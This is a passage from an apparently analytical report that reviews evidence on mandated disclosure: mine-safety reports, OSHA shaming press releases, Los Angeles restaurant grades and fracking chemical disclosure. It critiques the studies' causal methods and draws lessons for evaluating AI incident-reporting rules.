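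Injury reporting could also have changed. Mine operators report injuries at their mines to MSHA, so a company that expected more scrutiny might have reported fewer of them. Christensen and colleagues counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week. These are hard to hide, and false reporting can bring up to five years in prison. Section 1503 requires companies to list deaths but not other injuries, so hiding a nonfatal injury would not have improved the financial report.

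After companies had to tell shareholders about every serious citation, serious citations fell, and so did minor ones, which don't go into the reports. Inspectors have some discretion and might have recorded serious violations as minor ones to spare companies the disclosure, but minor citations should then have risen. Systematic downgrading is therefore unlikely, though inspectors could have become more lenient about everything.

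Finally, some dangerous work may have moved to other owners. Registered owners became about 4% more likely than others to close their most injury-prone mines. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on such mandates, warns that harmful activities can shift to firms that don't have to report. If private mines took over some of the dangerous work, part of the 13% drop in injuries was a transfer to those mines. The working paper found no increase in sales of dangerous mines to private owners, but production can move without a sale.

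Mines with registered owners very probably became safer relative to other mines. How much of this is due to the financial reports is less certain, because the comparison with 2006 is the only check on the effect of the disaster.

### Investors as the audience

Christensen and colleagues looked for a governance response among investors. Before the law, share prices did not change measurably in the five trading days around an imminent danger order on MSHA's website. After the law, when the company also had to file a notice, they fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market. A company's first notice lowered its share price by about 2% over two days and later ones by about half a per cent, as we would expect if investors learned something new from the first notice. Mutual funds reduced their holdings slightly in quarters with an order before the law, and by more than twice as much after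 it.

These price estimates are noisy, and several are barely statistically significant. More importantly, 114 of the 151 companies never filed such a notice between 2010 and 2014, so investors can't have punished them for one. Pressure from investors could explain these companies' improvement only if managers acted to avoid a first notice or worried about the regular reports. Christensen and colleagues say they can't assess how much other mechanisms mattered, such as executives' embarrassment at what they had to sign.

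Opinions also differ on how far to generalise. Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, ask when a filing with the SEC would spread information that is already public elsewhere. Olsen (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same mine-safety rule. Section 1503 requires companies to report even citations too small to matter to an investor, and Olsen argues that such mandates are unlikely to achieve governments' goals until research establishes where the threshold should be. The AI risks that companies now describe to the SEC also differ from mine citations, which name a place, a date and a broken rule. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies often leave out the type of AI risk that later causes an incident.

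### Press releases above a secret cutoff

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most American workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of them in a year. David Michaels, who ran the agency, hoped that press releases about serious violators would also teach and deter nearby employers in the same industry, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press. When it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, The Gainesville Times ran the story the same day.

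OSHA's regional offices had long made their own decisions about press releases. In May 2009, headquarters told them to issue one whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this rule for a regression discontinuity design, which could be biased if people manipulated penalties to fall on one side of the cutoff. OSHA told only its own staff about the rule, so an employer facing a penalty of $41,000 could not know that bargaining it down by $2,000 would keep the company out of the newspaper. OSHA's staff did know, and could have adjusted penalties to fall above or below the cutoff. But there is no sign that anyone did, since workplaces just above and just below it had similar numbers of earlier inspections and violations and were about equally likely to have a union.

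Johnson's main interest was in the neighbours of the penalised workplaces. His calculation has these steps:

1. Take the workplaces with penalties close to the cutoff, some above it and some below.
2. For each one, find the other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km.
3. Count the violations that inspectors found at those neighbours over the next three years.
4. Compare the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff with the neighbours of workplaces just below it.

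Neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3. This understates the effect of a press release, because the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. If the releases are the only reason for the difference, about a quarter of the cases produced all of it, so one release led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection (0.40 / 0.24), a fall of 73%.

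Johnson repeated the calculation for larger circles:

| Distance from the penalised workplace | Change in violations at the cutoff | Rise in the chance of a release | Effect of one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 km | −0.40 | 24 points | −1.68 |
| up to 10 km | −0.26 | 30 points | −0.84 |
| up to 25 km | −0.30 | 37 points | −0.81 |
| up to 50 km | −0.24 | 36 points | −0.66 |

The effect was largest near the penalized workplace, as we would expect if employers learned of the penalty from local news. It was also larger in places with small newspapers, which were more likely to print the story. It did not clearly fade within three years. Serious accidents also seem to have become rarer, though there were far fewer of them to count.

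The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 5 km estimate has a standard error of 0.64, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The upper end is more than the average workplace had to begin with.

Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would have to carry out 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The figure covers the whole area within 50 km. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), he counted about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry in that area after a release. Johnson (2022) says that these workplaces improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. Multiplying the two gives about 230, close to the published number. But in Johnson (2017), a draft of the same article, he had already reported the 73% fall in violations within 5 km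 and concluded only that a release was worth at least 40 inspections. The estimate for close neighbours hardly changed between the versions, so much of the increase must come from how he converted a fall in violations into inspections. It seems safer to say that a release achieved far more than one inspection than to rely on 210.

### Companies that nobody named

Most of the benefit of the press releases came from improvements at nearby workplaces they didn't name. Because of this interference, the problem described in the previous section, a researcher who compared the named workplaces with their neighbors would have missed most of the benefit and might have concluded that shaming does nothing. The evidence on the named workplaces themselves is weaker. They had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than workplaces just below the cutoff, but the difference shrinks by more than half and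 is no longer statistically significant when inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents are excluded.

Johnson avoids the problem by comparing two groups of unnamed workplaces: those near a workplace that was named and those near one that narrowly avoided being named. But employers anywhere in the country, including those in both groups, may improve safety after reading about a penalty in a trade magazine. His design therefore measures the local effect of one more press release, not the total effect of OSHA's policy.

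The 13% figure for the mines calls for the same caution. It is too low if private owners learned from their competitors' safety reports, and too high if those owners took over dangerous work.

### Why strong unions seem to matter

A manager might respond to a neighbour's bad press because she fears that workers will quit, demand higher pay or insist on safer machines. Workers with a strong union are better able to do these things. Johnson therefore grouped counties by how common unions were among the workplaces OSHA had inspected there, and states by whether they had a right-to-work law. These laws let employees of unionised firms refuse to pay union fees, and they tend to weaken unions.

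In counties with many unionised workplaces, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 km. It had no measurable effect in other counties. Similarly, violations per inspection fell by 1.7 in states without right-to-work laws and did not improve in states with them. According to the draft, a workplace did not need its own union for violations to fall, as long as unions were strong in the area.

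The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) concludes that companies made changes only when they faced the threat of union action. The evidence does not fully support this. Whether a penalty close to OSHA's cutoff fell above or below it was as good as random, but union strength was not randomly assigned to counties, and places with strong unions also have different industries and politics. Unions may also help workers call in OSHA, in which case managers were afraid of inspectors rather than their own employees. The estimates for weakly unionised areas are also too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

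Johnson tested one alternative explanation, that managers simply used the press releases to find out which rules OSHA cared about. Violations of the rules the penalised workplace had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, as did violations of all other rules. The first kind was rarer to begin with, so its proportional fall was larger (25% against 15%), and some managers may have learned OSHA's priorities this way. But this can't explain the whole effect, because a manager who only wanted to follow those priorities would have had no reason to fix other violations.

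If Johnson's explanation is right, we can't assume the average effect would be the same in another industry without asking who there could pressure companies as the workers did. It was enough that some readers of the local newspaper worked for a nearby company and could make trouble for it. They didn't need to understand OSHA's rules or choose a different product. The people whom an AI system harms often can't put such pressure on its developer.

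### Violations that inspectors never saw

Johnson counts violations at workplaces that OSHA inspected, and a press release may change which workplaces those are. Some inspections follow a complaint or a serious accident. His appendix shows why this matters even if chance decides which areas get a press release. Let Y be a workplace's violations, A = 1 if it is near a named workplace, and I = 1 if an inspector visits. The difference in violations among the inspected workplaces is then the sum of two parts:

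- causal effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1, I = 1]
- selection bias = E[Y(0) | A = 1, I = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0, I = 1]

The second part is the difference that would exist between the two inspected groups even if press releases did nothing. It can be large. In an invented example, a town has two dangerous workplaces with ten violations each and eight ordinary ones with two each. Without a press release, accidents bring inspectors to both dangerous workplaces. They also visit two ordinary ones, and find an average of six violations across the four. With a press release, each dangerous workplace repairs the one machine that would have caused its accident and changes nothing else. The inspectors now visit four ordinary workplaces and find an average of two violations. Recorded violations per inspection have fallen by four, but the average across all ten workplaces has fallen only from 3.6 to 3.4.

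The bias can also go the other way. If a press release encourages workers at the worst employers to complain, inspectors will go there more often and find more violations, even if no workplace has become more dangerous. AI incident counts can be distorted in the same way, because a developer that attracts more journalists may appear to have more failures.

One remedy is to look only at inspections that were not prompted by recent events at the workplace. OSHA plans some of its visits in advance, usually as part of a campaign on a particular industry or hazard. Johnson's appendix reports that, in these planned inspections alone, a press release reduced penalties at neighbouring workplaces by about 43%, compared with 45% in all inspections. The estimate for planned inspections is less certain (p = 0.07), but its similar size suggests that a change in which workplaces get inspected does not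 explain most of the result.

This is less of a problem with the mines, because the law requires MSHA to inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, whether or not there have been accidents or complaints.

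## Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 the television station KCBS sent undercover reporters into restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles County. The county passed an ordinance the next month, and from 16 January 1998 restaurants outside the county's 88 cities had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Inside a city, posting was voluntary until the city adopted the rule, which most of the large ones did within a year. As with the mines, inspectors were already visiting, and the cards showed the results to people who could act on them.

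In *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that after the county introduced grades, inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. They compared hospital admissions in the county with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by about 20%.

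This result was unusually attractive because it concerned illness rather than restaurants' rule violations. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung and colleagues made the grades their model of targeted transparency. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the critics of mandated disclosure, at one point treated the grades as a success, though they later expressed doubts. Jin and Leslie themselves argued for the policy in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards* (2005).

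Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted restaurant grades after 2003. Their online appendix (2018) lists 44 that considered some form of hygiene disclosure, and in 27 of them officials or commentators cited the fall in illness. New York City set aside $3.2 million for its grading scheme, raising its food safety programme's budget by about 19%. The scheme began in 2010, and two years later the mayor credited it with fewer salmonella cases and hospital admissions, according to Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*.

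### A decline that started in 1994

Nobody re-examined the original hospital figures for nearly 15 years. Ho and colleagues first repeated the calculation with data from the same state agency and got similar results. They estimated a fall of 27% where posting was mandatory and 24% where it was voluntary, both within the margin of error of the published 20%.

They then extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009, with one year missing. Over the longer period, food-related admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the original data began. The cause was a salmonella outbreak in Southern California, one of the largest outbreaks in the state's history. Five counties there reported that infections of the type linked to eggs had risen by 700% to 1,782% in six years. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with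 testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and salmonella declined across the region.

Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but has not graded restaurants in modern times. These are the salmonella cases per 100,000 people that Ho and colleagues found in each county's illness reports:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
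| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year Los Angeles introduced grades, cases fell by about 20% there and by about 41% in Orange County.

Northern California had no such outbreak to recover from. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole rest of the state therefore violates the parallel trends assumption, because admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen faster than elsewhere even without grades. Jin and Leslie couldn't see this in their data, which started a year after the peak.

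### The same effect in counties that changed nothing

Ho and colleagues next ran a placebo test on the other nine counties of Southern California, none of which changed its grading policy between 1995 and 1999. They applied the original model as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. Since the counties had no adoption dates of their own, Ho and colleagues gave them a randomly shuffled version of the Los Angeles pattern of mandatory and voluntary posting.

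The model nevertheless showed a fall of about 24% for mandatory posting and 27% for voluntary posting, nearly the same as in Los Angeles. In more than 80% of a thousand shuffles of the pattern, the imaginary grades had a statistically significant effect.

The test cannot tell us what the grades really did, however.

 

### A missing term in the model

The model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles not only with other places but also with other illnesses, namely digestive disorders unrelated to food, such as ulcers. Grades should not affect ulcers, so a change in both kinds of admission would point to some other cause. The full version of this design, called triple differences, subtracts one difference-in-differences from another:

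effect = (change in food-related admissions, Los Angeles − elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions, Los Angeles − elsewhere)

This requires four separate trends, but the original model allowed only three. It let the two kinds of admission move separately in Los Angeles and forced them to share a single trend elsewhere. Ho and colleagues show the consequence with invented numbers:

| | Food-related | Other digestive |
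|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −10% | +10% |
| Elsewhere, true change | −10% | +10% |
| Elsewhere, change in the model | 0% | 0% |

The two places have identical trends, so the true effect is (−10 + 10) − (10 − 10) = 0. The model instead averages the −10% and +10% changes elsewhere to get zero, and then calculates an effect of (−10 − 0) − (10 − 0) = −20%. The real data were roughly similar, since food-related admissions fell across California while other digestive admissions rose.

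Adding the missing interaction term gives the two kinds of admission their own trends everywhere. It does not make the effect disappear by itself, as these estimates for mandatory posting in 1995–1999 show (converted here from logarithms to percentages):

| Comparison area | Illnesses counted as food-related | Original model | With the missing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of California | original list | −27% | −18% |
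| Rest of California | original list plus campylobacter | −26% | −10% |
| Rest of Southern California | original list | −27% | 0% |

The 18% fall is still statistically significant. The other two corrected estimates are not, and both come from analyses that also account for the salmonella outbreak. One uses Southern California, which had the same outbreak, as the comparison. The other adds campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, so that salmonella makes up less of the total.

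The estimate of zero effect is imprecise, however. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, and data for 1993–2009 narrow it only a little. Ho and colleagues removed the evidence for a 20% reduction, but they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

### Spillover or outbreak?

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stand by their original conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They agree that the fall is pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This would be interference, as with OSHA's press releases, and would make Southern California a bad comparison group.

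Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the interaction term are "more trustworthy", but reject the spillover explanation. Their weakest argument is that spillovers would also have invalidated the original design. That is true, but cleaner restaurants in part of the comparison group would have made the original estimate too small.

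Their argument from timing is much better. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each once or twice a year, so it took months to hand out the grade cards. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Yet the model shows an effect of the same size across Southern California within the first quarter of 1998, and the decline in illness had begun four years earlier. San Diego is also about 120 miles from Los Angeles, so few people can have been eating in both. The appendix also reports a test of whether the KCBS broadcasts frightened restaurants in other counties into cleaning up. Illness fell no faster inside the station's coverage area than outside it, although that estimate is imprecise.

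The two sides also disagree about earlier trends. Jin and Leslie tested them with data from 1995 onwards and found no significant difference between Los Angeles and any comparison group. Handan-Nader and Ho added data from 1993 and 1994, along with the missing terms, to the same test. They found a clear difference between Los Angeles and Northern California (p < 0.01), weaker evidence of a difference from the rest of the state as a whole (p = 0.08), and no significant difference from Southern California (p = 0.79).

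Researchers still disagree about whether to count campylobacter. Jin and Leslie cite a study reporting that it rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants. Handan-Nader and Ho cite another that traces nearly half of confirmed cases to restaurant food, and they point out that Jin and Leslie included campylobacter in a later article. On the main question, the outbreak is a far more likely explanation than spillovers because it accounts for the decline both before and after 1998.

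Even a proven fall in illness would not have shown how much the cards contributed. The same ordinance required restaurant managers to take a food safety course. The county also hired dozens of inspectors and closed restaurants at three times the usual rate.

### Cleaner kitchens, perhaps

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand, and they say they have no evidence against them. Jin and Leslie repeat in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* that grade cards significantly improved hygiene. If they are right, customers and restaurants responded to the cards, and only the last link of the chain, from response to fewer failures, lacks support.

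According to the appendix, the evidence that restaurants with better hygiene scores cause fewer outbreaks is quite mixed. Scores can also rise without any change in the kitchen, for example if inspectors become reluctant to mark a restaurant down once a lower grade could drive away customers.

### Rules that follow a bad year

Los Angeles adopted its grades because of a television report, so their overlap with the end of the outbreak seems to have been an unlucky coincidence. But many safety rules overlap with the end of a spike in failures because legislators tend to act when failures are unusually frequent.

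Suppose AI developers in one country average 10 serious incidents a year, with chance variation from year to year. After a year with 16, the legislature makes them publish incident reports. The best forecast for the following year is 10, a fall of 38%, even if nobody reads the reports. A neighbouring country that had 10 incidents in both years doesn't help as a comparison group, because difference-in-differences would give (10 − 16) − (10 − 10) = −6 and count the whole return to normal as an effect of the law.

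A spike can also end because somebody removes its cause, as the egg producers did. The improvement is then real and lasting, but the rule did not cause it.

Researchers can guard against both mistakes by starting their data well before the spike, as Christensen and colleagues did with the mines, and by choosing a comparison group that had the same spike, such as Orange County. A study of an AI law whose data start in the year of the scandal would repeat the mistake made in Los Angeles.

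### A trial in Seattle and King County

Random assignment deals with outbreaks more directly. Ho and colleagues were planning such an experiment for Seattle and the rest of King County when they found the problem with the Los Angeles data. They wanted to use hospital admissions for foodborne illness as the main outcome, but found that admissions varied too much for the experiment to reliably detect even a 20% reduction.

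Food-related hospital admissions are rare and come in clusters. Los Angeles, with five times the population of King County, averaged only 213 salmonella admissions a year in 1995–1999, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases. In 2014, a single outbreak linked to the poultry company Foster Farms made 490 Californians ill and put 38% of them (about 186 people) in hospital. That equals nearly a fifth of the food-related admissions that Jin and Leslie counted in the whole state in a typical year. When Ho and colleagues simulated policies with the Californian hospital data, the corrected model detected a true 20% reduction less than half the time, even for areas about the size of Los Angeles. This result made them wonder how the original study had found such a clear effect.

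The King County trial therefore counted reported illnesses instead. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every area eventually receives the intervention, in random order. Handan-Nader and Ho say the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in illness and found no evidence of a health benefit. They cite their own unpublished manuscript for this. A trial of that size could still have missed a reduction of 5 or 10%.

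## Disclosure rules for hydraulic fracturing

Hospital admissions for food poisoning were too rare to show reliably whether restaurant grades worked. Water pollution is easier to study because public agencies sample American rivers and streams year-round. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) used 325,351 measurements to test whether oil and gas companies polluted less after states made them disclose more about hydraulic fracturing, or fracking.

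In fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil or gas. Some of the fluid comes back up, followed by very salty water from the rock. This wastewater can reach rivers through spills, leaks from storage pits or untreated discharge. Since 2005, federal law has exempted most fracking from the drinking-water rules that would have made companies report the chemicals they inject.

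In August 2010 Wyoming became the first state to require disclosure, and the other 15 states in the study had followed by March 2015. For each new well, the operator must disclose its name, the exact location, the dates of the work and the chemicals in the fluid. The deadline is typically 30 to 120 days after drilling starts or the well is complete. Most of these disclosures go to FracFocus, a public website.

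In these forms, unlike in the mine reports and the OSHA press releases, companies describe their own ordinary operations, as AI developers do in system cards. Many observers doubted that the rules would help. They pointed to exemptions for trade secrets and the lack of penalties for false or missing reports, as Bonetti and colleagues noted in a summary of an earlier version of their paper. The forms also omit the composition of the wastewater, and tracing a polluted stream to one operator is very hard.

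### An outcome that operators do not report

Bonetti and colleagues measured pollution using the concentrations of four salts in surface water: chloride, bromide, barium and strontium. Fracking wastewater contains high levels of all four because the deep rock does, and they don't biodegrade. The measurements cover 2,209 watersheds (areas that drain to a common point) in the 16 states from 2006 to 2019. Most come from US Environmental Protection Agency and US Geological Survey databases. The study also used the locations and dates of 154,324 fracking wells.

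None of the measurements depend on the disclosure forms, so an operator can't make a river look cleaner by filling in a form differently. The measurements also cover years before the rules and watersheds without fracking. Studies of the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of toxic emissions, lacked data on emissions from before companies had to report them.

Self-reported outcomes, such as the chemicals in fracking fluid, are hard to interpret. After the rules took effect, operators reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals. But the earlier figures come only from operators that disclosed voluntarily. Bonetti and colleagues expect these operators to have been cleaner than average, which would hide part of any real decline. Trade-secret exemptions could instead exaggerate the decline, since an operator with an exemption can leave out a chemical's name. The salt measurements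 avoid both problems because they don't depend on what operators report.

The measurements could still have changed if agencies sampled more often, or in different places, once fracking became controversial. The number of measurements in watersheds with fracking rose by about one every five months relative to other watersheds in the same state, but not relative to closer neighbours. The model also compares each monitoring station with itself over time, so adding a station on a clean stream would not look like an improvement.

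### Salt concentrations after the rules

Bonetti and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. The treated watersheds had at least one fracking well before their state's rule, and the comparison watersheds never had any. One version of the model compares watersheds in the same state, and the other compares only those in the same sub-basin, a smaller area with an average of seven watersheds in the sample. Close neighbours are more likely to have similar farming and road salt use, but there are fewer of them to compare.

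These are the estimated changes, converted from logarithms to percentages:

| Salt | Measurements | Same state | Same sub-basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 188,329 | −18% | −11% |
| Barium | 72,703 | −9% | −6% |
| Strontium | 48,536 | −4% | −4% |
| Bromide | 15,783 | −10% | +5% |
| All four together | 325,351 | −14% | −9% |

Neither bromide estimate is statistically significant, perhaps because agencies rarely measure bromide. Within sub-basins, the strontium estimate isn't significant either, and the barium estimate is significant only at the 10% level, judging by its standard error. The combined result depends heavily on chloride, which makes up 58% of the measurements.

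The margins of error for the combined estimates treat each watershed as a separate piece of evidence. But there were only 16 state rules, and a good year for operators in Pennsylvania could affect every watershed with fracking in that state. When Bonetti and colleagues allowed for this, both combined estimates were significant only at the 10% level.

We also learn little about Texas from the average, because the state has 42% of the wells but only 3% of the measurements. Ohio and Pennsylvania together supply 48% of the measurements.

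The health benefit is unknown. Earlier work by the same researchers found that fracking raised salt concentrations, but to levels well below toxicity limits. In Inside Climate News' *Surface Water Vulnerable to Widespread Pollution From Fracking, a New Study Finds*, Leuz said there wasn't enough public data to analyse substances that might be more dangerous.

### Other reasons for cleaner water

Fracking brings money and people into an area, and the farms and houses that follow can also affect its water. Bonetti and colleagues therefore ran the same model on dissolved oxygen, faecal bacteria and phosphorus, which are not signs of fracking wastewater. They found no consistent change, although phosphorus fell by 3% in the within-state comparison. The estimates for bacteria are too imprecise to be very useful.

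Another placebo test used watersheds that had only conventional wells, to which the rules did not apply. The four salts fell there by 4% in the within-state comparison and by 5.5% within sub-basins. Neither fall is statistically significant, and Bonetti and colleagues conclude that nothing happened. That conclusion is too strong for the sub-basin comparison, because 5.5% is more than half of the 9% fall in watersheds with fracking, and its margin of error is wide enough to include 9%. The within-state comparison is more reassuring, since the salts fell by 4% in these watersheds and by 14% in those with fracking.

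Five states (Ohio, Pennsylvania, Montana, North Dakota and Utah) introduced disclosure alongside other regulatory changes, and a new rule on wastewater pits could reduce pollution by itself. Bonetti and colleagues added controls that count each state's wastewater rules and drilling standards over time. The estimates stayed at 13–17% within states and 8–9% within sub-basins. But a count gives a minor amendment the same weight as a ban on discharging wastewater. Leaving out the five states would be a more direct check, though it would remove 58% of the measurements.

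Year-by-year estimates show no rise in salt concentrations in watersheds with fracking shortly before the rules. We would expect such a rise if states had adopted the rules after unusually bad spills, in which case pollution might have returned to normal anyway, as salmonella did in Los Angeles. Concentrations fell in the first year after a rule, fell further in the second and then stayed roughly level. The estimated decline remains after adjusting for recent changes in each watershed's water quality.

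Bonetti and colleagues also tested whether a state's income, politics, education, employment, past drilling or internet searches about fracking predicted when it adopted its rule. None was a statistically significant predictor, but with only 16 states, the test could have detected only the strongest relationships.

Water flows downhill, so cleaner drilling in a treated watershed may also improve a comparison watershed downstream, which would make the estimated effect too small. When Bonetti and colleagues kept only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the estimated fall increased from 9% to 15% within sub-basins and from 14% to 16% within states. The larger change within sub-basins makes sense because the watersheds there are closer together.

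### When early adopters are the comparison group

A difference-in-differences design can give a wrong estimate when places adopt a rule at different times, even if parallel trends holds. Suppose pollution would stay at 100 in two states without a rule. The rule cuts it by 5 in its first year and by 15 from the second year onwards.

| State | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (rule from 2011) | 100 | 95 | 85 |
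| Late adopter (rule from 2012) | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The early adopter is not a suitable comparison group for the late adopter between 2011 and 2012 because the effect of its rule is still growing, even though its policy does not change. Subtracting the early adopter's change in pollution from the late adopter's gives (95 − 100) − (85 − 95) = +5, so the rule appears to have increased pollution when it actually reduced it in both states.

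The standard regression for such data, known as two-way fixed effects, has one term for each place and one for each date. It averages many two-group comparisons, some of which can be faulty in this way. These don't bias the result if the effect is the same everywhere and appears at once. The fracking rules seem to have taken about two years to reach their full effect, so bias is a real possibility here.

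Several newer estimators avoid this problem by never using places that already have the rule as a comparison group. Callaway and Sant'Anna, Sun and Abraham, and Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess each developed one. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille developed another, along with a diagnostic test for effects with negative weights, which the regression subtracts from the average instead of adding. Stacked regression, which Cengiz and colleagues introduced in a study of minimum wages, is simpler. It analyses each adoption separately, comparing the adopting place only with places that have never had the rule or don't have it yet, and then averages the results.

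Bonetti and colleagues used stacked regression and the diagnostic test, but none of the other estimators. Their main model was less exposed than most because it mainly compares watersheds with fracking to nearby ones that never had any. When each state counted equally, the stacked estimates were falls of 21% within states and 10% within sub-basins. Weighting states by their number of watersheds brought the estimates close to the original 14% and 9%. Drawing comparison watersheds from all 16 states reduced the sub-basin estimate to 7%, which is not statistically significant. The diagnostic test found negative weights, mostly after 2016, but leaving out those years almost eliminated them without changing the main results.

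Salt levels therefore probably did fall after the rules, and the rules explain the fall better than any of the alternatives above. The size of the fall is less certain, particularly in the five states that changed other regulations at the same time.

### What the operators changed

Bonetti and colleagues looked at water monitoring stations within 15 km of a well and probably downstream from it. Salt concentrations there rose between 91 and 180 days after a company started drilling, roughly when the most wastewater comes to the surface. After the disclosure rules took effect, this spike was 22% smaller. The timing suggests that companies handled wastewater better, since a general improvement in the river would not be tied to that stage of a well's life. But this test compares earlier wells with later ones and has no comparison group, so better technology could explain part of the change.

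Companies also drilled about 7% fewer new fracking wells, relative to conventional ones, but this accounts for less than a tenth of the fall in salt. Wells produced as much oil and gas as before. Operating more cleanly is also the cheaper response for a company that wants to keep producing. Bonetti and colleagues cite estimates that a well costs between $4 million and $12 million, and that preventing leaks adds about $800,000 and proper wastewater treatment about $1.6 million.

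The evidence that the rules reduced spills is much weaker than it first appears. Bonetti and colleagues had data on major spills and similar incidents from Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Pennsylvania. They estimate that the rules reduced the chance of a wastewater incident in a given watershed and month by about 6 percentage points. The average chance over the whole period was only 4.5%, so the estimate implies that the rules prevented most such incidents.

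The dates of the rules are one reason not to trust this number. All four rules took effect between 15 February and 16 April 2012, and every state in the spill data had a rule after that. The model also removes any change common to all watersheds in a month, so its estimate of the rules' effect is based only on the two months when some of the four states had a rule and others didn't. Two months is too short for a new well to reach the stage when most of its wastewater comes up.

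### Newspapers, volunteers and protests

Bonetti and colleagues argue that the rules worked through public pressure. The forms gave journalists and campaigners something specific to discuss, and operators became more careful because they feared bad publicity, stricter regulation or a ban. In Wyoming, for example, environmental groups went to court in 2012 over about 150 chemicals that companies wanted to keep secret.

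After the rules, local newspapers published more articles on the environmental effects of fracking, and local environmental groups reported more volunteers. Protests also became more frequent, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. These increases began only after the rules, which is some evidence that public pressure did not produce the rules. However, all the counties in this analysis were in states that eventually adopted a rule, so early adopters served as a comparison group for later ones. Bonetti and colleagues used stacked regression only for the water results.

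If public pressure matters, water should improve most where people are best able to apply it. These are the estimated changes in salt within sub-basins:

| How the watersheds were divided | More pressure | Less pressure | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper before the rule, or none | −17% | −9% | 0.10 |
| Local environmental group before the rule, or none | −13% | −9% | 0.09 |
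| News coverage increased, or did not | −20% | −6% | 0.01 |
| Number of volunteers increased, or did not | −30% | −9% | 0.005 |
| Many wells with publicly traded owners, or few | −13% | −6% | 0.01 |

The public-pressure account correctly predicts the direction of all five differences. If places with no newspaper had improved as much as the rest, that would have been evidence against it. Bonetti and colleagues also find larger improvements in states with earlier filing deadlines, and slightly lower salt concentrations after each major improvement to the FracFocus website.

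But, as with union strength in the OSHA study, nobody assigned newspapers to counties at random. A county with its own paper may also have more residents, better-funded regulators or larger companies that can afford new equipment. Any of these could make a disclosure rule more effective, or speed up improvements in wastewater handling over the same years regardless of the rule. The same applies to environmental groups and publicly traded companies. Comparing each county with its own past doesn't solve this, because the question is why some counties changed more than others.

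The differences are largest in the rows on news coverage and volunteers, but they are also the hardest to interpret because both were measured after the rules began. A serious spill could bring reporters and volunteers to a county and also force the operator to replace its leaking pits. Coverage would then increase as water quality improved, even if no operator cared about the coverage. The first two rows avoid this problem because the newspapers and groups existed before the rules, but the evidence for a difference there is weaker.

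Salt also fell by about 9% in places without a local newspaper and in places without a local environmental group. Regional media or the threat of a statewide ban may have put pressure on operators there too, but some of the improvement could have had other causes.

Operators may instead have learned from each other's forms, for instance by copying the chemical mixes of more productive wells. But Bonetti and colleagues found no significant difference in water quality between places where the chemicals changed a lot and places where they changed little, or between places with large and small gains in productivity. More importantly, the forms don't describe how a company stores or transports wastewater, so competitors could hardly have learned from them how to do it better. Learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the cleaner water, but operators could have been responding to the public,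 their investors or their regulators. To find out which, researchers would need to vary the pressure on operators, for example by choosing at random which ones receive public complaints.

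## Audits and inspections assigned at random

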